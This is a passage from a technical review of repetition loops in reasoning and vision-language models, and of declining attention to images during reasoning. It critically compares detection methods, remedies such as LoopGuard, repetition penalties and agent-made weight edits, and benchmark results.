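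These small errors were correlated over time. The path that the model ranked first on one visit was also first on the next visit 80 percent of the time, so the model kept walking into the same dead end. At temperature 0, it took its most visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44 percent of the tests. If the errors had varied randomly from visit to visit, greedy decoding would have picked a new path most of the time and soon found the right one.

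The model's preference for a path must come at least partly from what it learned, not just from having recently written that path down. The path ranked second also stayed the same on 60 percent of consecutive visits, even though the model never takes its second choice with greedy decoding.

Here, raising the temperature increased accuracy to about 99 percent, and at temperature 1 the walks were no longer than those in the training data. The learned probabilities are nearly right, so a little randomness is enough to break the loops. Pipis and colleagues also removed the loops at temperature 0 by training on walks that favoured unexplored paths.

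Hard choices and correlated errors can also combine, as they did in a network with ten paths. The training walks took the right path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a model returning from a wrong path can recognise it and assigns it the same 0.125 as in training. The model can't distinguish the other nine, so they share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding picks the most probable path, so it chooses the same wrong one again.

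### Two loops in real chains

Pipis and colleagues looked for the same patterns in OpenThinker3-1.5B's reasoning chains at temperature 0. In one AIME problem, twelve letters are grouped into pairs, and each pair is put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the last word in an alphabetical list contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly but ended up endlessly repeating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order.

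Pipis and colleagues tested whether progress was still possible from the text before the final loop. They cut the chain where that loop began and had the student and teacher each continue it 50 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 then checked the continuations for ideas that would help solve the problem. It found such ideas in 34 of the teacher's continuations but only 1 of the student's. This fits the risk-aversion account, in which the student gives too little probability to steps that make progress.

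The other problem is to count the eight-digit numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The model made a mistake about the sums of the digits, reached a contradiction and started again, repeating the same mistake several times in a row. When the two models continued from the first contradiction at a temperature of 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 attempts and the student in 19.

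Later in this chain, the student kept repeating the same sets of three digits. When the teacher continued from that point at temperature 0, it also got stuck in a loop in all five attempts. The step may have been hard for the teacher too, but the text already contained several rounds of the student's repetition, which may be able to cause looping even in a model that rarely loops by itself.

These two chains make the proposed causes plausible, but they can't show how common each cause is. Real reasoning also doesn't divide neatly into five forward steps and one step back.

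### How repetition feeds itself

*Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for loops. In its idealised model, as the context becomes very long, the next token comes to depend only on the current one. Greedy decoding would then always follow a given token with the same next token. Because the vocabulary is finite, some token would eventually recur, and the output would repeat from there.

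Real models also use earlier text, which can strengthen a loop. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) fed a language model sentences repeated up to 100 times and measured the probability of each token. After a sentence had appeared once, more than 90 percent of its tokens were more probable the second time. The average token probability kept rising with further repetitions until it levelled off, even for strings of random words. It rose faster for sentences that were more probable from the start, which greedy decoding tends to produce.

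In a hypothetical model with a constant 30 percent chance of leaving a loop each round, fewer than one loop in a thousand would last 20 rounds. If the chance started at 30 percent but halved each round, about half of all loops would never end.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the effect in the star graph by making one in every thousand training walks go back and forth between the start and the hub. The longer the model had been looping, the closer its probability of going back rose towards 1. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without wrong turns, the average number of returns per walk increased from about 6 to 34. Real training data also contain some highly repetitive text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) divides the usual explanations of loops into those based on the training text and those based on the trained network, including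 its copying circuits. The star-graph result suggests that the two kinds of cause act together, since a few repetitive examples made an existing loop much harder to leave.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention. The models they examined put most of their attention on the first few tokens and the most recent ones, which gives a V-shaped curve when plotted by position. Once a model has repeated itself for a while, the recent tokens are all repetition, so it bases its next prediction on that repetition. Its internal vectors also become almost identical from one repetition to the next. These measurements don't prove that attention keeps the model in the loop, because any model that attends to recent text will attend to repetition if the recent text contains nothing else.

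Removing the repeated text is a more direct test. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *LoopGuard* by editing the cache, where a model stores the vectors that attention needs from earlier tokens so that it doesn't compute them again. Their program monitors the last 256 tokens for signs of repetition, such as few distinct tokens or a run of near-certain predictions. If the signs persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache but keeps the beginning of the prompt and a sample of the remaining text.

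Xu, Wu and colleagues tested LoopGuard on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, using tasks designed to trigger loops and a limit of 2,500 tokens. At temperature 0, the models looped in 93.5 to 100 percent of their outputs without LoopGuard and in 1.3 to 2.7 percent with it. This is good evidence that the repeated text sustains a loop once it has started. The researchers also argue that reusing the cache makes loops more stable, but reusing a complete cache should make no difference, because it contains the same vectors the model would get by recomputing them. Their argument is more convincing for methods that save memory by keeping only the tokens that get the most attention, since those methods may keep the repeated text and discard everything else.

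The low loop rates probably overstate how well LoopGuard works, because two of its warning signs use the same measures and thresholds that Xu, Wu and colleagues used to count loops in the results. LoopGuard also intervened three to five times in most outputs, so the models evidently tended to start repeating themselves again.

A repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, is simpler but can damage text that needs repetition. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong penalty to one of Google's small Gemma 4 models while it wrote computer code. The model began replacing a standard command with one that doesn't exist, and 22 of 30 outputs ran to the token limit.

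### Loops of words and loops of meaning

A model stuck in a loop may repeat the same words or make the same failed argument in new ones. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a chain as looping if the model repeatedly resumes from a partial solution that it has already found to be wrong, whatever the wording. A substantial share of failed chains on AIME 2025 looped in this way, under both greedy decoding and random sampling.

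Duan and colleagues studied how one kind of loop turns into the other. They tested models on 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits or solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and distinguished loops of digits from loops of statements. The table gives the percentage of responses with each kind for some of the models:

| Model | Training | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
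|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-base | No instruction or reasoning training | 20.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.8 | 0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning-trained | 17.1 | 44.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning-trained | 14.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning-trained | 18.9 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning-trained | 26.4 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Reasoning-trained | 4.4 | 0.3 |

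All kinds of models repeated digits in loops, but loops of statements were common only in reasoning-trained models. This supports the idea that reasoning chains full of restating and checking make such loops more likely. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between model size and looping overall. But in both the R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 families, loops of statements became rarer as the models got larger, as Pipis and colleagues also found. In Qwen3, loops of digits became more common with size, which hid this decline in the overall rate.

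Loops of statements typically began when a model got stuck and kept starting new attempts with words like "But" and "Wait". To trace the meaning of these attempts, Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. In one reasoning chain they plotted, the model cycled through the same groups in varied wording before it began repeating itself verbatim.

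This gives some advance warning. Duan and colleagues trained a classifier to give each sentence a score $x_i$ for how much the model's internal state resembled a loop, and added up the scores with the rule

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r),$$

where $r$ is the average score in chains without loops. A single high score soon fades, but a series of them pushes $S_i$ over a threshold and sets off an alarm. Across eight models, the method caught 64 to 76 percent of loops before the verbatim repetition began, usually 40 or more sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of healthy chains.

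That is too many false alarms for a program that stops a chain at every alarm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains will loop. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's detection rate of 76 percent and false alarm rate of 28 percent, the program would correctly stop 38 chains and wrongly stop 266.

Methods that look only for repeated words may miss repetition in varied wording, a limitation Xu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge in LoopGuard. Suppressing verbatim loops can also leave the underlying problem in place. Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 models for long lists, such as every episode of a television series, and edited a small part of each network to reduce repetition. When the two larger models were allowed several thousand tokens, the edits mostly replaced verbatim loops with endless self-correction. The models kept generating text that questioned an episode title, announced a fresh start and returned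 to the same title, apparently because they couldn't recall the right one.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested a training method that penalises the token at which a loop begins and favours plausible alternatives. On 400 prompts chosen because they tend to cause loops, a detector for repeated text flagged 181 outputs from Qwen3.5-4B before the training and none afterwards. But the trained model still reached the token limit on 113 of those 181 prompts. Developers use this method, for example in *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models.

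## Repetition in models that read images and video

Small reasoning-trained models often loop when answering questions about images. *Don't Blink* (Raghu and Pandev, 2026) tested three such models on 900 questions each from three image benchmarks, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Qwen3-VL-2B looped until it reached the limit on 187 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B on 10, and GLM-4.6V-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 3. Qwen3-VL-8B left another 65 answers unfinished without a detected loop, and Qwen3-VL-2B left 48. Whether those answers were free of loops depends on how loops are detected.

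### What counts as a loop

Raghu and Pandev count a chain as a loop if it reaches the token limit, fewer than half of the four-token sequences in its last quarter are distinct, and a standard compression program shrinks the whole text to less than 15 percent of its size. Such programs store a repeated passage as a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks the most. *Keel* applies the 15 percent rule to the last 6,000 characters of an answer that has reached the token limit. *VIDEOSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies descriptions of videos and flags an output of any length if it repeats a five-token sequence.

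The narrowest measure is the adjacent repetition rate, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Tokens Are Anchors*, define for an output of $M$ tokens as

$$\text{adjacent repetition rate} = \frac{\text{tokens identical to the token before them}}{M-1}.$$

Suppose a model reading the umbrella chart writes "The top of the bar is halfway between 40 and 50, so Tuesday is 45" a hundred times and then hits the limit. If we treat each word as a token, the sequence "The top of the bar" occurs 100 times. Only 15 of the text's 1,497 four-word sequences are distinct, or 1 percent. Its last 6,000 characters compress to about 2 percent of their size. All three detectors would flag this output, but its adjacent repetition rate is zero, because that measure only counts words that directly follow themselves, as in "45 45 45".

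The five-token test has the opposite weakness. It flags a sound answer that uses "the top of the bar" twice, and long texts are more likely to repeat such a phrase. When Cao and colleagues cut the captions in one training set to 300 words, 86.4 percent of them still contained a repeated five-word sequence.

The compression tests are stricter, but they can miss loops that start late or have a long cycle. If ordinary reasoning compresses to about a third of its size, a loop must fill more than half of the chain before the whole text compresses to less than 15 percent. Raghu and Pandev's detector would therefore miss a loop that began at token 6,000 of 8,192. *Keel*'s test would catch that loop, but not one with a cycle longer than 6,000 characters.

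These tests are weakest at detecting paraphrased loops. If the model keeps rechecking Tuesday's bar in new words, most four-word sequences stay distinct and the text compresses about as much as ordinary reasoning. The five-token test may flag such a chain because some phrase recurs by chance, but it would flag many chains without loops for the same reason.

The adjacent repetition rate does suit the diffusion models that Zhao and colleagues examined. These models start from a fully masked answer and fill in several positions at a time instead of writing from left to right. To save computation, the software can reuse vectors from earlier rounds, but these become outdated as more of the answer appears. On 500 image descriptions of up to 512 tokens, reusing vectors raised LLaDA-V's adjacent repetition rate from 0.2 to 14.3 percent. A correction that strengthens attention between neighbouring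 tokens and accounts for the model's uncertainty about them lowered the rate to 1.2 percent. Ordinary VLMs don't have this problem because their stored vectors stay valid, so the result has little bearing on loops in reasoning chains.

### Loop rates on six benchmarks

*Keel* (November 2026) has the most detailed figures for reasoning about images. It covers Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, which each answered 7,011 questions once, at a temperature of 0.6 and with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The table shows the percentage of answers that reached the limit and the percentage that did so in a loop:

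| Benchmark | Task | 0.8B: at the limit | 0.8B: in a loop | 2B: at the limit | 2B: in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 28 | 25.4 | 17 | 13.0 |
| MathVerse | Problems written inside the image | 57 | 52.2 | 36 | 28.7 |
| MMStar | Broad multiple choice | 27 | 25.9 | 17 | 14.1 |
| HallusionBench | Yes-or-no questions on misleading images | 13 | 12.9 | 9 | 8.4 |
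| POPE | Whether an object is present | 2 | 1.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | Where to click on a screen | 49 | 49.3 | 28 | 27.9 |

Nearly all of the smaller model's unfinished answers ended in verbatim repetition. The rates on ScreenSpot-v2 are surprisingly high given that finding a button takes few logical steps. In the published examples, the models repeatedly propose the same click or keep working out where the target lies relative to the same neighbouring icons. They may keep checking because they have no good way to confirm a coordinate.

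On mathematics problems, the models rederive the angles of one right triangle or alternate between the same two remarks about a line. On HallusionBench, one model repeatedly lists the same two screwdrivers. In two other HallusionBench examples, the model gives an answer and then keeps reasoning until it reaches the limit, much as the Phi-4 models do on contest mathematics. The published examples include only questions that the model answered correctly after a repair, so they may make loops look easier to fix than they usually are.

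### Tracing the loops inside the network

*Keel* repairs the small model using GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, as an agent that can inspect and change the small model's weights. The agent receives a summary of how the small model failed on 512 practice questions. It may run the small model up to 40 times on batches of questions, but it may not train it. Several agents work independently, and a separate program tests their edits on 1,000 questions that none of them has seen. An edit passes if it clearly reduces the number of answers that reach the limit and raises accuracy.

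For the 0.8B model, the winning agent compared internal vectors during loops with those for the same tokens in ordinary reasoning. In each of 15 middle and upper layers, it found a direction $u$ along which the two differed. It then changed the matrix $W$ that determines what the layer's attention block passes on:

$$W' = W - \tfrac{1}{2}\,u\,(u^{\top}W).$$

This halves the block's output along $u$ and leaves the part at right angles to $u$ unchanged. If the block used to add 4 units in the loop direction, it now adds 2.

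The agent's tests suggest that the direction affects looping. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, removing it completely from the attention outputs lowered the loop rate by 31 percentage points. Strengthening it raised the rate by 19 points, and removing a random direction of the same size changed the rate by 4 points. Removing the loop direction from the other main part of each layer, a small network that processes each position separately, raised the rate by 25 points. On the 2B model, two agents changed five attention heads in three middle and upper layers.

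Edits outside the attention outputs can also interrupt loops, which casts doubt on *Keel*'s conclusion that the loops are located in those outputs. *Keel* compares its attention edit with an earlier edit of the 0.8B model, published in a blog post the same month, in which GPT-6 Astra changed only the position-by-position networks of two layers. The earlier edit lowered the average loop rate from 27.9 to 1.5 percent, while the attention edit left it at about 5 percent.

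The earlier edit also came from an agent that worked on text-only mathematics. It still transfers well to pictures and screenshots, which is good evidence that these loops arise mostly in the language model, for the reasons already known from text. None of the edits that *Keel* selected from the original weights changed the vision encoder.

*Keel* nevertheless argues that an agent needs to see the images, but its evidence is a single failed edit by an agent that couldn't see them. That edit reduced unfinished answers by 7.1 points and failed the test only because accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The standard error on accuracy was 1.6 points, so the edit could easily have passed on another run.

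### Comparing the remedies

The simpler remedies in the comparison also need no training. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount, here 1.5, from the raw score of every token the model has already used. At temperature 1, this makes a used token about 4.5 times less likely relative to an unused one. Reflection suppression bans words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often open a new attempt.

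Budget forcing lets the model reason for up to 15,360 tokens. The software then inserts a one-sentence notice that time is limited, ends the reasoning and leaves 1,024 tokens for the answer. Directional ablation edits the model's weights to remove some or all of one direction from the outputs of every layer. That direction is the difference between the average internal vectors of failed and correct answers.

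The table gives average accuracy and average loop rates over the six benchmarks, in percent:

| Remedy | 0.8B: accuracy | 0.8B: loops | 2B: accuracy | 2B: loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 27.9 | 65.2 | 15.8 |
| Reflection suppression | 52.4 | 16.4 | 68.7 | 8.5 |
| Presence penalty | 52.7 | 9.4 | 70.3 | 2.5 |
| Directional ablation | 52.9 | 3.5 | no useful edit | – |
| Budget forcing | 53.5 | 3.5 | 71.3 | 1.4 |
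| *Keel*'s edit of the original weights | 51.9 | about 5 | 70.4 | about 3 |
| Blog post's edit | 55.0 | 1.5 | – | – |
| *Keel*, full method | 56.1 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.3 |

The full method has the best averages, but it combines several remedies. On the 0.8B model, it adds a second edit to the one from the blog post, and on the 2B model, it adds budget forcing to its own edit. By itself, *Keel*'s edit of the original weights does about as well as a presence penalty on the 2B model and slightly worse on the 0.8B model. A presence penalty is a single software setting, whereas the agents that produced the winning edits each worked for 8 to 12 hours.

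Some of the differences are also small. The full method beats the blog post's edit by 1.1 points on the 0.8B model, but the 95 percent interval just includes zero. On the 2B model, it beats budget forcing by 1.0 point, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.95.

Budget forcing benefits when answers are easy to guess. On HallusionBench, it raised the 0.8B model's accuracy from 61.1 to 69.0 percent, above the full method's 65.7. The software forced 13 percent of the answers there, and because the questions are yes-or-no, random guesses would get half of those right, which alone could account for most of the gain. Budget forcing also lets a loop run for thousands of tokens before stopping it, while the edits avoid that computation. On ScreenSpot-v2, the 0.8B model's average output fell from 8,900 tokens to 4,800 with *Keel*'s first edit and to 1,300 with the full method.

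The loop rates may overstate the edits' benefit, because the detector misses paraphrased loops. On MathVerse, *Keel*'s edit of the original 0.8B weights lowered the share of verbatim loops from 52 to 8 percent, but the share of answers that reached the limit fell only from 57 to 47 percent. *Keel* describes most of the remaining unfinished answers as long reasoning that doesn't repeat itself. Some of them may be the same loops in varied wording, as in the Gemma models that Lazaridis and colleagues edited. On ScreenSpot-v2, the edit lowered both shares from 49 percent to below 10, so it did make the model finish more of its answers there.

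### What an unfinished answer hides

Since an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong, a benchmark score is a product:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers finished} \times \text{accuracy on finished answers}.$$

On *Keel*'s practice questions, the 0.8B model finished 53.1 percent of its answers and got 64.3 percent of those right, for an accuracy of 34 percent. Most of the answers counted as wrong were unfinished, so the low score does not mean that the model misread or misunderstood two thirds of the images.

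Raghu and Pandev's counts show how this can distort a comparison. On 300 MathVista questions, Qwen3-VL-2B finished 239 answers and got 188 of them right, or 79 percent. Qwen3-VL-8B finished 285 and got 223 right, or 78 percent. If unfinished answers count as wrong, the scores become 63 and 74 percent, and the whole gap comes from failing to finish. The smaller model probably finished the easier questions, though, so the two may not be equally good at MathVista.

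A loop can also hide a second failure, since the model might have answered wrongly even if it had finished. *Keel* compared the original models, question by question, with versions whose weights had been edited. The original 0.8B model reached the token limit before answering 1,916 questions. After the edit, it got 465 of these right and 764 wrong, and still reached the limit on 687. The original 2B model reached the limit on 1,192 questions. After the edit, it got 519 of these right and 265 wrong, and left 408 unfinished.

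The contrast is clearest on ScreenSpot-v2. The edited 2B model clicked in the right place on 245 of the 358 questions it had previously lost to looping, so it could usually find the target once it stopped looping. The edited 0.8B model was right on only 162 of 627 such questions and wrong on 400, so it usually couldn't find the target even when it stopped looping.

Some benchmarks treat lost answers differently. In October 2026, *AgentVQA* tested 22 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about web pages, first-person videos, robots, games and spatial planning. GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a reasoning-trained model with 9 billion parameters, scored 35.4 percent, slightly below its base version's 36.3 percent. *AgentVQA* links the lower score to "thinking loops" like the one about the triangle and the circle.

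The evidence for that link is weak. *AgentVQA* gives one example and no loop rate, and a gap of nine questions in a thousand could easily be chance. The reasoning version even did better on first-person videos and games. More importantly, the evaluation skips an answer when the software can't find a choice in it, instead of marking it wrong, so a loop that leaves no recognisable choice couldn't lower the score. Loops could still affect the score if the software picked up an option mentioned in an unfinished chain of reasoning, but *AgentVQA* doesn't report how many answers it skipped.

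Cao and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can also miss repetition. LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2, a video model, answered 83.6 percent of questions correctly when the clip's description contained repetition and 86.6 percent when it didn't. For a closely related model, the figures were 84.9 and 84.7 percent. A one-letter answer is too short to contain a loop, so these models can score well on questions about a video that they can't describe without repeating themselves.

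### Repetition in video descriptions

Cao and colleagues tested ten video models on 10,000 clips of up to three minutes, using greedy decoding. These models describe a clip without a long reasoning chain. With eight frames per clip, the share of descriptions containing a repeated five-token sequence ranged from 3 percent for LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 to 91 percent for ShareGPT4Video.

Most of this repetition was mild. With 32 frames, 72 percent of Molmo2-8B's descriptions contained repetition, but only 23 percent reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, and only 9 percent contained a five-token sequence that occurred more than four times. A short loop that filled much of the output would repeat far more often than that, so at least 14 percent of the descriptions probably reached the limit with something looser than a short loop. The same three figures for ShareGPT4Video were 82, 17 and 11 percent.

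Cao and colleagues tested how the video affects repetition by changing only the visual input on a subset of 800 clips. The table shows the percentage of outputs with repetition. In the static version, the model received the same frame 16 times.

| Model | No video | Black frames | Random noise | Static | 16 real frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2 | 56 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2-Video-Only | 85 | 11 | 0 | 30 | 68 |
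| ShareGPT4Video | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 85 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 27 | 63 |

Every model repeated itself less on the static version than on real frames, although the difference for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct is negligible. This suggests that monotonous images don't cause the repetition. The repeated phrases mostly identify the same people, objects and places again, often by the colour of someone's clothes. A new frame can prompt the model to mention the woman in the green shirt again, for example. Length may also explain part of the pattern, since there is little to write about a black screen and a short text has fewer chances to repeat a five-word phrase. Unusually, the two LLaVA-Video models invented a frame-by-frame story without any video and then repeated themselves.

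These two models differ only in their training data. Both learned from LLaVA-Video-178K, whose captions average 1,055 words and use "continues to" about twice each. The Video-Only version was trained on no other kind of visual data, and it repeats itself far more. Repetitive captions can't be the whole explanation, because Molmo2-8B was trained on captions with very little repetition and still has one of the highest repetition rates.

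Small changes to a video can also trigger repetition. When Cao and colleagues replaced 2 of 32 frames with frames from another video, LLaVA-Video-7B-Qwen2's repetition rate rose from 8 to 17 percent. Blurring the same two frames raised it only to 10 percent. They attribute such increases to disrupted continuity between neighbouring frames. As evidence, they report that across eight ways of altering the video, the rise in repetition had a correlation of 0.81 with the change in similarity between neighbouring frames.

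That correlation doesn't support their explanation. It is positive, so larger drops in similarity went with less repetition. It also depends almost entirely on one case, shuffling all the frames, which disrupted continuity most and slightly lowered the repetition rate. Without that case, the correlation in the published values is about −0.17. The frame-replacement test is better evidence that an abrupt change of content can trigger repetition.

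A repetition penalty was the only one of the usual software settings that reduced repetition much. It resembles a presence penalty but scales the scores of already-used tokens by a factor. For the Video-Only model, a factor of 1.3 lowered the repetition rate from 61 to 10 percent. Random sampling at a temperature of 0.7, without a penalty, left the rate at 60 percent and raised the share of outputs that reached the length limit from 12 to 20 percent.

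The penalty made the descriptions less faithful to the video. A separate text model answered questions about the clips from the descriptions alone. It got 64.1 percent right using descriptions written without the penalty and 59.5 percent using those written with it. For one clip, the original description used "in the black shirt" 13 times in 432 words. With the penalty, the model wrote 417 words without repetition but added groceries and a phone that weren't in the video. When the model is kept from repeating itself but still writes just as much, it can fill the space with hallucinations.

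Cao and colleagues also tried querying the model again with the frames shuffled, reversed, thinned out or sampled at double speed. This removed the repetition from 41 percent of the affected descriptions without changing the model or the decoding settings, and took an average of about three queries per clip.

### Does a looping model still use the image?

Models may loop because they stop using the image and continue only from their own text. *Keel* reports evidence for this in the 0.8B model. An agent took reasoning chains the model had already written and measured how much more probable their tokens were with the real image than with a plain grey one. The real image made the tokens more probable at the start, but this effect faded as the reasoning grew longer and vanished inside loops.

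Cao and colleagues measured visual attention in the Video-Only model with 32 frames. In descriptions with repetition, the video's share of attention fell from 19.3 percent over the first 50 tokens to 9.6 percent over the last 50. In descriptions without repetition, it fell from 19.0 to 9.5 percent. They conclude that the drop in attention to the video doesn't explain the repetition.

The two findings are compatible because a model can attend to an image that has little effect on its next word. Suppose a word early in a chain has a probability of 0.6 with the real image and 0.3 with the grey one, a difference of 0.69 in log-probability. Inside a loop, the preceding text makes the same word almost certain, so its probability might be 0.999 with the real image and 0.998 with the grey one, a log-probability difference of only 0.001. The image's measured influence would fall almost to zero even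 if the model still attended to it as before.

The vanishing influence in *Keel* may therefore result from repetition rather than cause it. The agent that made one of the 2B edits came to a related view, that its edit kept some chains from entering loops but didn't repair perception inside them.

The attention result is also limited because it comes from one model and averages over all layers and attention heads, which could hide a change in the few heads that matter most for reading the image. Most of the repetitive descriptions were also mild. On the full set of clips, only about one in eight of this model's repetitive outputs ran to the token limit, so the comparison shows little about what happens in long loops.

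### Loops in larger models

In the Qwen families, larger models loop less often. The average rate in *Keel* falls from 27.9 percent at 0.8 billion parameters to 15.8 percent at 2 billion, and Raghu and Pandev's count falls from 187 at 2 billion to 10 at 8 billion. But the largest model in Cao and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B-Qwen, repeated itself in 18 to 29 percent of its descriptions, at least as often as a 7-billion-parameter model from the same series.

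There is much less evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *AgentVQA* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 but documents a loop only in GLM-4.1V-Thinking. It didn't measure loop rates for any model, so the lack of other examples doesn't show that the larger models never loop. The few loops that Duan and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.1 came from text problems, and that model is more than a year old.

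Outsiders would also struggle to detect loops in these models. Many providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so researchers can't test the full text for repetition. An unusually long response or a missing answer could come from a loop or from a hard problem that needed more tokens than the limit allowed.

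## Declining attention to the image during reasoning

Attention to the image also falls in chains that never loop. Cao and colleagues found that it roughly halved over the course of a video description, whether or not the text repeated itself. The drop is often larger when a model reasons about a single picture. This could be harmless, because once a chain contains the four values from the umbrella chart, the model can subtract without the chart. It could also explain why a model gets a bar wrong late in its reasoning. Much of the evidence fits both readings.

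### Measuring attention to the evidence

Huang and colleagues' formula for visual attention describes a single attention calculation. A model performs hundreds of these for every token it writes, one for each head in each layer, so researchers have to decide which ones to average. Raghu and Pandev average over all the heads in a layer and then over a chosen set of layers $\mathcal{L}$. Their measure of visual attention at step $t$ is

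$$V_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \bar{a}^{(\ell)}_{t,v},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of visual tokens and $\bar{a}^{(\ell)}_{t,v}$ is the average weight that the heads in layer $\ell$ put on visual token $v$. Attention to the evidence is the same sum over a smaller set $\mathcal{B}$, the visual tokens that overlap the regions needed to answer the question:

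$$A_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|} \sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal{B}} \bar{a}^{(\ell)}_{t,v}.$$

Suppose we measure attention in two layers and draw a box around the bars of the umbrella chart. At the first token of the chain, one layer puts 12 percent of its weight on the chart and the other 8 percent, so $V$ is 0.10. The boxed part gets 3 and 1 percent, so $A$ is 0.02. By the end of the answer, the chart gets 3 and 1 percent, and the box 0.8 and 0.4 percent. $V$ has then fallen by 80 percent to 0.02, and $A$ by 70 percent to 0.006. The model attends less to the chart overall, but the share of that attention on the relevant part has risen from 20 to 30 percent.

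To choose the layers, Raghu and Pandev used 100 other images with boxes around the evidence. For each layer, they estimated the probability that a random token inside the box gets more attention than a random token outside it, which would be 0.5 by chance. They kept six neighbouring layers around the best one. For two Qwen3-VL models, these were the first six layers, where the probability peaked at about 0.75 to 0.77. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, they were near the middle of the network.

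### How far attention falls

The main experiment used the same three models and 900 questions as the loop counts, with 300 each from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level science and engineering problems. Two annotators drew boxes around every region a model would need to answer each question. Of the 2,700 responses, 2,375 ended normally. Raghu and Pandev measured attention in these responses at seven points: the first token of the reasoning, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the way through the reasoning, the last token of the reasoning, and the first and last tokens of the answer.

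The table shows the average percentage of attention at the first and last of these points, and how much of it disappeared in between:

| Model | Benchmark | Whole image | Loss | Evidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MathVista | 9.5 → 1.7 | 83% | 1.7 → 0.3 | 82% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | HallusionBench | 12.5 → 4.4 | 65% | 1.5 → 0.7 | 57% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MMMU-Pro | 8.2 → 1.2 | 85% | 1.9 → 0.3 | 84% |
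| Qwen3-VL-8B | MathVista | 11.5 → 1.5 | 87% | 2.4 → 0.3 | 86% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HallusionBench | 17.2 → 3.8 | 78% | 2.4 → 0.5 | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMMU-Pro | 9.9 → 0.9 | 91% | 2.9 → 0.3 | 90% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MathVista | 13.3 → 4.3 | 68% | 3.9 → 1.2 | 69% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | HallusionBench | 14.1 → 1.7 | 88% | 2.8 → 0.3 | 91% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | MMMU-Pro | 9.1 → 1.6 | 82% | 3.3 → 0.7 | 79% |

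The paper's main text gives the range for the evidence as 53 to 91 percent, but the appendix gives 57 percent for the lowest case. The appendix figure is probably more accurate, since the rounded values give 53 percent. Attention to the whole image fell in 94 to 100 percent of individual responses, depending on the model and benchmark.

Attention to the evidence fell about as much as attention to the rest of the image, so the decline isn't evidence-specific, although Raghu and Pandev call it that. In both Qwen models, the evidence even received a slightly larger share of the remaining visual attention, as in the umbrella example. The data do rule out the more reassuring possibility that the models reduced their attention only to the irrelevant parts of the image.

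Part of the drop is dilution, since the image's share of attention tends to shrink as text accumulates. The comparison also uses the most extreme pair of points, and the last token of an answer may be an option letter or a full stop, for which a model hardly needs the image.

### The first few hundred tokens

These figures can't show how quickly attention falls, because they include no measurement between the start and the 40 percent mark. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* measured attention at every token in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on four image benchmarks. Averaged over all layers and heads, attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then declined steadily, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. The highest value from any head in any layer also declined, so the decline isn't just an effect of averaging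 in heads that never attend to the image.

In Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-32B, visual attention was strongest in the middle layers. Raghu and Pandev measured attention in the first six layers of two other Qwen3-VL models, because those layers best distinguished the evidence from the rest of the image. Their figures may leave out the layers where these models take in most of the visual information. But attention also declined over time in the middle layers, so measuring different layers would probably have changed the percentages more than the direction of the trend.

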